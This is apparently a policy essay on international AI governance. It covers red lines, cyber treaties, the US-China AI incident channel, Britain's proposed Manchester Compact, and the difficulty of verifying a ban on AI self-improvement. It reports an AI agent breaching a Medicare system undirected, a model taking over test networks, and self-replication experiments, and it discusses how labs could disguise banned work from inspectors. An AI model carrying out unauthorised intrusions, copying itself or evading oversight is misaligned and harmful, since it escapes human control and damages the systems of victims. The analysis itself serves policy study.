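| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts, but no governments | No AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | No AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
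| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, but not China | Not among its examples of severe risks | Severe risks could come from "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". It said international cooperation was the best way to address them, a weaker claim than saying no state could manage alone. The governments offered no evidence for these statements, so their agreement shows what they were willing to say publicly but not how large the danger is.

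The summit also produced a promise to test advanced models before release. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes this as a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading AI companies, but the chair's statement on testing listed far fewer governments and did not include China. Chinese officials attended both days of the summit, though the South China Morning Post reports that the organisers did not invite them to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

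China, one of the two leading AI powers, also attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, the only one of these texts in which governments name self-replication. The ministers hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

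The Beijing red lines are the most specific, and they apply to what an AI system can do, whether or not it ever does it. By that standard, the best models have probably already crossed the line on cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra took over an undefended company network in all 12 test runs, and a similar attack on a real company could cause serious losses. The line on copying is harder to judge. Palisade's researchers asked open-weight models to copy themselves and prepared the target machines, so the models had both approval and assistance. The Beijing scientists could not impose consequences for crossing either line.

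### Duties and the agent nobody directed

Older rules on cyberattacks set higher standards for states, but they were written with human attackers in mind. The Medicare breach is a good test of these rules because nobody had told OpenAI's agent to attack anything.

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under one norm, states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts. In law, such an act must be attributable to a state, so the norm would not normally cover a company's stray AI agent or an independent criminal. Under another, states should help a country whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack. This applies whoever the attacker is, but an accident may not count as malicious. The norm on vulnerabilities fits AI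 better, because it calls for states to encourage responsible reporting and share remedies regardless of how a flaw was found.

Under an older duty in international law, called due diligence, a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. Mines have no operator once laid, so the duty could also cover an AI agent that no one is directing.

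The main limit on the duty of due diligence is that it depends on what a state knows. If the American government had not heard of the Medicare breach, it could hardly have broken the duty, and the duty does not clearly oblige a state to search its laboratories for accidents. States also disagree about whether the duty is binding law in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it is, while Britain and Israel have said that state practice does not yet establish such a rule.

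The Budapest Convention of 2001 places firmer duties on its roughly 80 parties, which include the United States, Britain and Australia but not China or Russia. They must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without right. They must also preserve electronic evidence for each other and keep a contact point open day and night. These duties apply when a person directs an AI agent, since the agent is then only a tool.

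They fit the Medicare breach badly, because a program cannot have criminal intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. The convention makes companies liable when poor supervision allows an offence committed for their benefit, but a person acting under the company's authority has to commit it. The gap may be smaller at the start of an investigation, when police do not yet know whether anyone sent the intruder. They can often treat the case as a crime and request evidence that would show whether someone did.

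The UN Convention against Cybercrime could extend similar duties to countries that never joined the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. States can sign until the end of 2026, and the treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Its offences also require intent. Because its evidence-sharing rules cover any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, human rights groups fear that governments will use them against their critics.

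Neither treaty would have brought the officers charged over NotPetya before an American court, because both let a state refuse to extradite its own citizens if it passes the case to its own prosecutors. Passing the case on achieves little when the suspects work for that state.

The Wassenaar Arrangement instead controls products. Its 42 members, which include the United States and Russia but not China, agreed in 2013 to license exports of systems specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software. This could cover a purpose-built attack agent even if no person steers it. But general-purpose models are not specially designed for intrusion, and the controls exempt software in the public domain, so an open-weight general-purpose model would probably fall outside the controls on both grounds.

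These rules all deal with attacks or the tools for carrying them out, and none limits a company that lets AI systems build their successors inside its own data centre.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington saw the talks as specialised risk management, while Beijing saw them more as a way to stabilise the overall relationship.

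The two governments restarted the dialogue in 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they discussed a protocol at a summit in Beijing in May to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Talks followed in September. Beforehand, Chen (2026) described them in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* as the first official talks devoted only to AI in President Trump's second term, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. But the exchanges took place during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

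According to an analysis from Fudan University, a practical reason to use trade negotiators is that they already meet often and have a stable channel. But a warning about an AI agent that has escaped into another country's networks would need people who understand the model and can reach the engineers running it.

Later in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if an agent accidentally enters a military network, because commanders would decide how to respond.

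The "super intelligence" dialogue between the U.S. and China takes its name from Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries' AI channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents and that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear from the start which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

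A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also reported that neither government had announced a date for the November talks. It is not publicly clear whether the talks took place.

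Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's official account describes no specific safety mechanism.

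Bessent gave the most concrete account of Shenzhen, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military action without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both armed forces kept to this, it would remove one route to catastrophe. But an accidental exchange might also begin with a defensive system responding automatically to suspicious network activity. The agreement would not clearly cover this, because each step could look too small to count as major military action.

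Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that without agencies to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The nuclear accident convention that states adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster offers a model for two of these missing pieces. Its parties must report an accident when released radioactive material could cross a border and affect another state's safety, and each must name a contact point that is always available. An AI convention could likewise require reports of effects abroad, for instance when a developer cannot account for an agent that has entered another country's computers.

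Even with a well-staffed channel, governments can share only what they know. If the agent in the Medicare breach had entered a Chinese hospital's network instead, and OpenAI had told the American government no sooner than it told Australia, Washington would have had no information with which to warn China for up to 83 days. A domestic rule requiring companies to report such incidents within days would help more than a faster telephone line.

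Governments may also hold back what they know, because a warning about an accident reveals something about a country's most advanced models. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the talks serve US security partly by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China therefore has good reason to say little in the talks.

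### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement among more countries. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global deal, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November, the day the AI Security Institute's letter appeared, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

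- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could become real duties, because outsiders can check whether a developer reported an incident or let inspectors in. Either guardrail might have shortened Australia's wait. The other two guardrails describe results that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. As announced, the Compact also sets no limit on automated AI research, although Burnham presented AI that builds itself as the main reason for urgency. A company could comply with the reporting and inspection guardrails while handing nearly all of its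 research to AI.

G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, about two weeks after Burnham's announcement, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before then. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, with a summit in Manchester (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not treaties.

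Either the United States or China can therefore stop the Compact from becoming more than a British proposal. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both countries. That support will be hard to get. Trump said in Shenzhen, eleven days before Burnham's announcement, that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Xi sounded more favourable to shared rules, but he has not had to accept inspections of Chinese laboratories.

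Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for seeking agreement first if separate national rules would conflict, but it is weaker for incident reporting, which Britain could require on its own from companies that sell there. The government already has a similar bill for cyberattacks, which would make essential services report serious ones within 24 hours.

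If the G20 does not agree in 2027, a draft could still be useful later. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could produce lasting agreements if governments have prepared treaty frameworks and red lines in advance. The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents supports this, since states had discussed the idea for years before Chernobyl made it urgent. But an AI crisis might also turn governments against each other, especially if they could not establish who caused it.

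### Who would have to slow down

The United States and China each suspect that the other wants AI guardrails because it is behind. Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for the talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand. Either view could make a government doubt that the other side's safety concerns are sincere.

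American policy gives China some reason for suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its chip controls, including limits on Chinese use of rented computing power abroad. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. A common speed limit combined with chip controls would look to China like a way to make the American lead permanent.

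Many people in the West worry that China would sign an agreement and ignore it, leaving only democratic countries to slow down. Before the Bletchley summit, Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to any agreement made there. The same worry would apply to any rival whose laboratories outsiders cannot inspect, and Chinese officials could raise it about the United States.

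Another objection is that safety rules protect the companies that already lead. If testing and inspection cost $20 million for each new model, that would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would favour companies that sell access to closed models, most of them American. At Bletchley, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called instead for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms.

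A rule can benefit its supporters and still address a real danger. Attackers do use open-weight models, for example. It is more useful to ask whether leading companies also accept rules that burden them. Larsen and Dean's cap on computing for capabilities research would mainly restrict the largest laboratories, and a rule could exempt small developers by applying only above a certain amount of computing power. Anthropic's conduct supports both sides of this argument, since it let METR examine its records but would not give the British parliament the full report.

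### Why a ban on self-improvement is hard to check

Other governments can find evidence of whether a state meets its duties against cybercrime. They can read its laws, count how many of their requests for evidence it answered, and learn whether it prosecuted a suspect they had named. There is usually also a victim with a reason to complain. A state can still cheat by pretending that it cannot find a hacker it employs, but that excuse becomes hard to believe after enough unanswered requests.

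Self-improvement has no immediate victim. It happens in data centres that also run ordinary research, using the same chips and much the same code. An inspector would have to establish who made the decisions, and no instrument measures that. If a treaty required a person to approve every experiment and an AI system proposed 500 a day, one employee could approve them all in an eight-hour shift by spending just under a minute on each. The company would be following the rule, but the employee would have little real control.

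Random inspection works only if the inspector can recognise a violation. Suppose 5 per cent of the jobs in a data centre break the ban, and an inspector examines 100 at random. An inspector who recognises half of the forbidden jobs has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the company disguises them so well that the inspector recognises only one in twenty, the chance falls to 22 per cent. Disguising them would be fairly easy, because an experiment that makes a model safer can look much like one that makes it more capable.

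METR could estimate Anthropic's pace only roughly even with the company's help, and inspectors from a rival state would probably see less. If they saw more, they could give their own government the methods that Anthropic refused to publish for fear of speeding up its competitors. Verification would then accelerate the race that the treaty was meant to slow.

Failures to comply would also be more serious under a ban on self-improvement than in cybercrime cooperation. If a state fails to help with one cybercrime case, others can press it to do better in the next. Other states might discover a violation of the ban only after a laboratory had built the system the ban was supposed to prevent.

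The difficulty comes from trying to forbid a capability, so a ban on offensive cyber capability would face it too. An exploit can be a few lines of code on a laptop, and defenders also write exploits to test their own systems. States have found it more practical to make rules about attacks and evidence than to outlaw the capability.

For self-improvement, large computing facilities are the easiest thing to verify. A hundred thousand H100 chips use more than 100 megawatts with their cooling, so a site of that size is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips without reading any secret code. But a limit on chips would also slow useful work, and it would have to be tightened regularly as the computing needed for a given level of performance fell.
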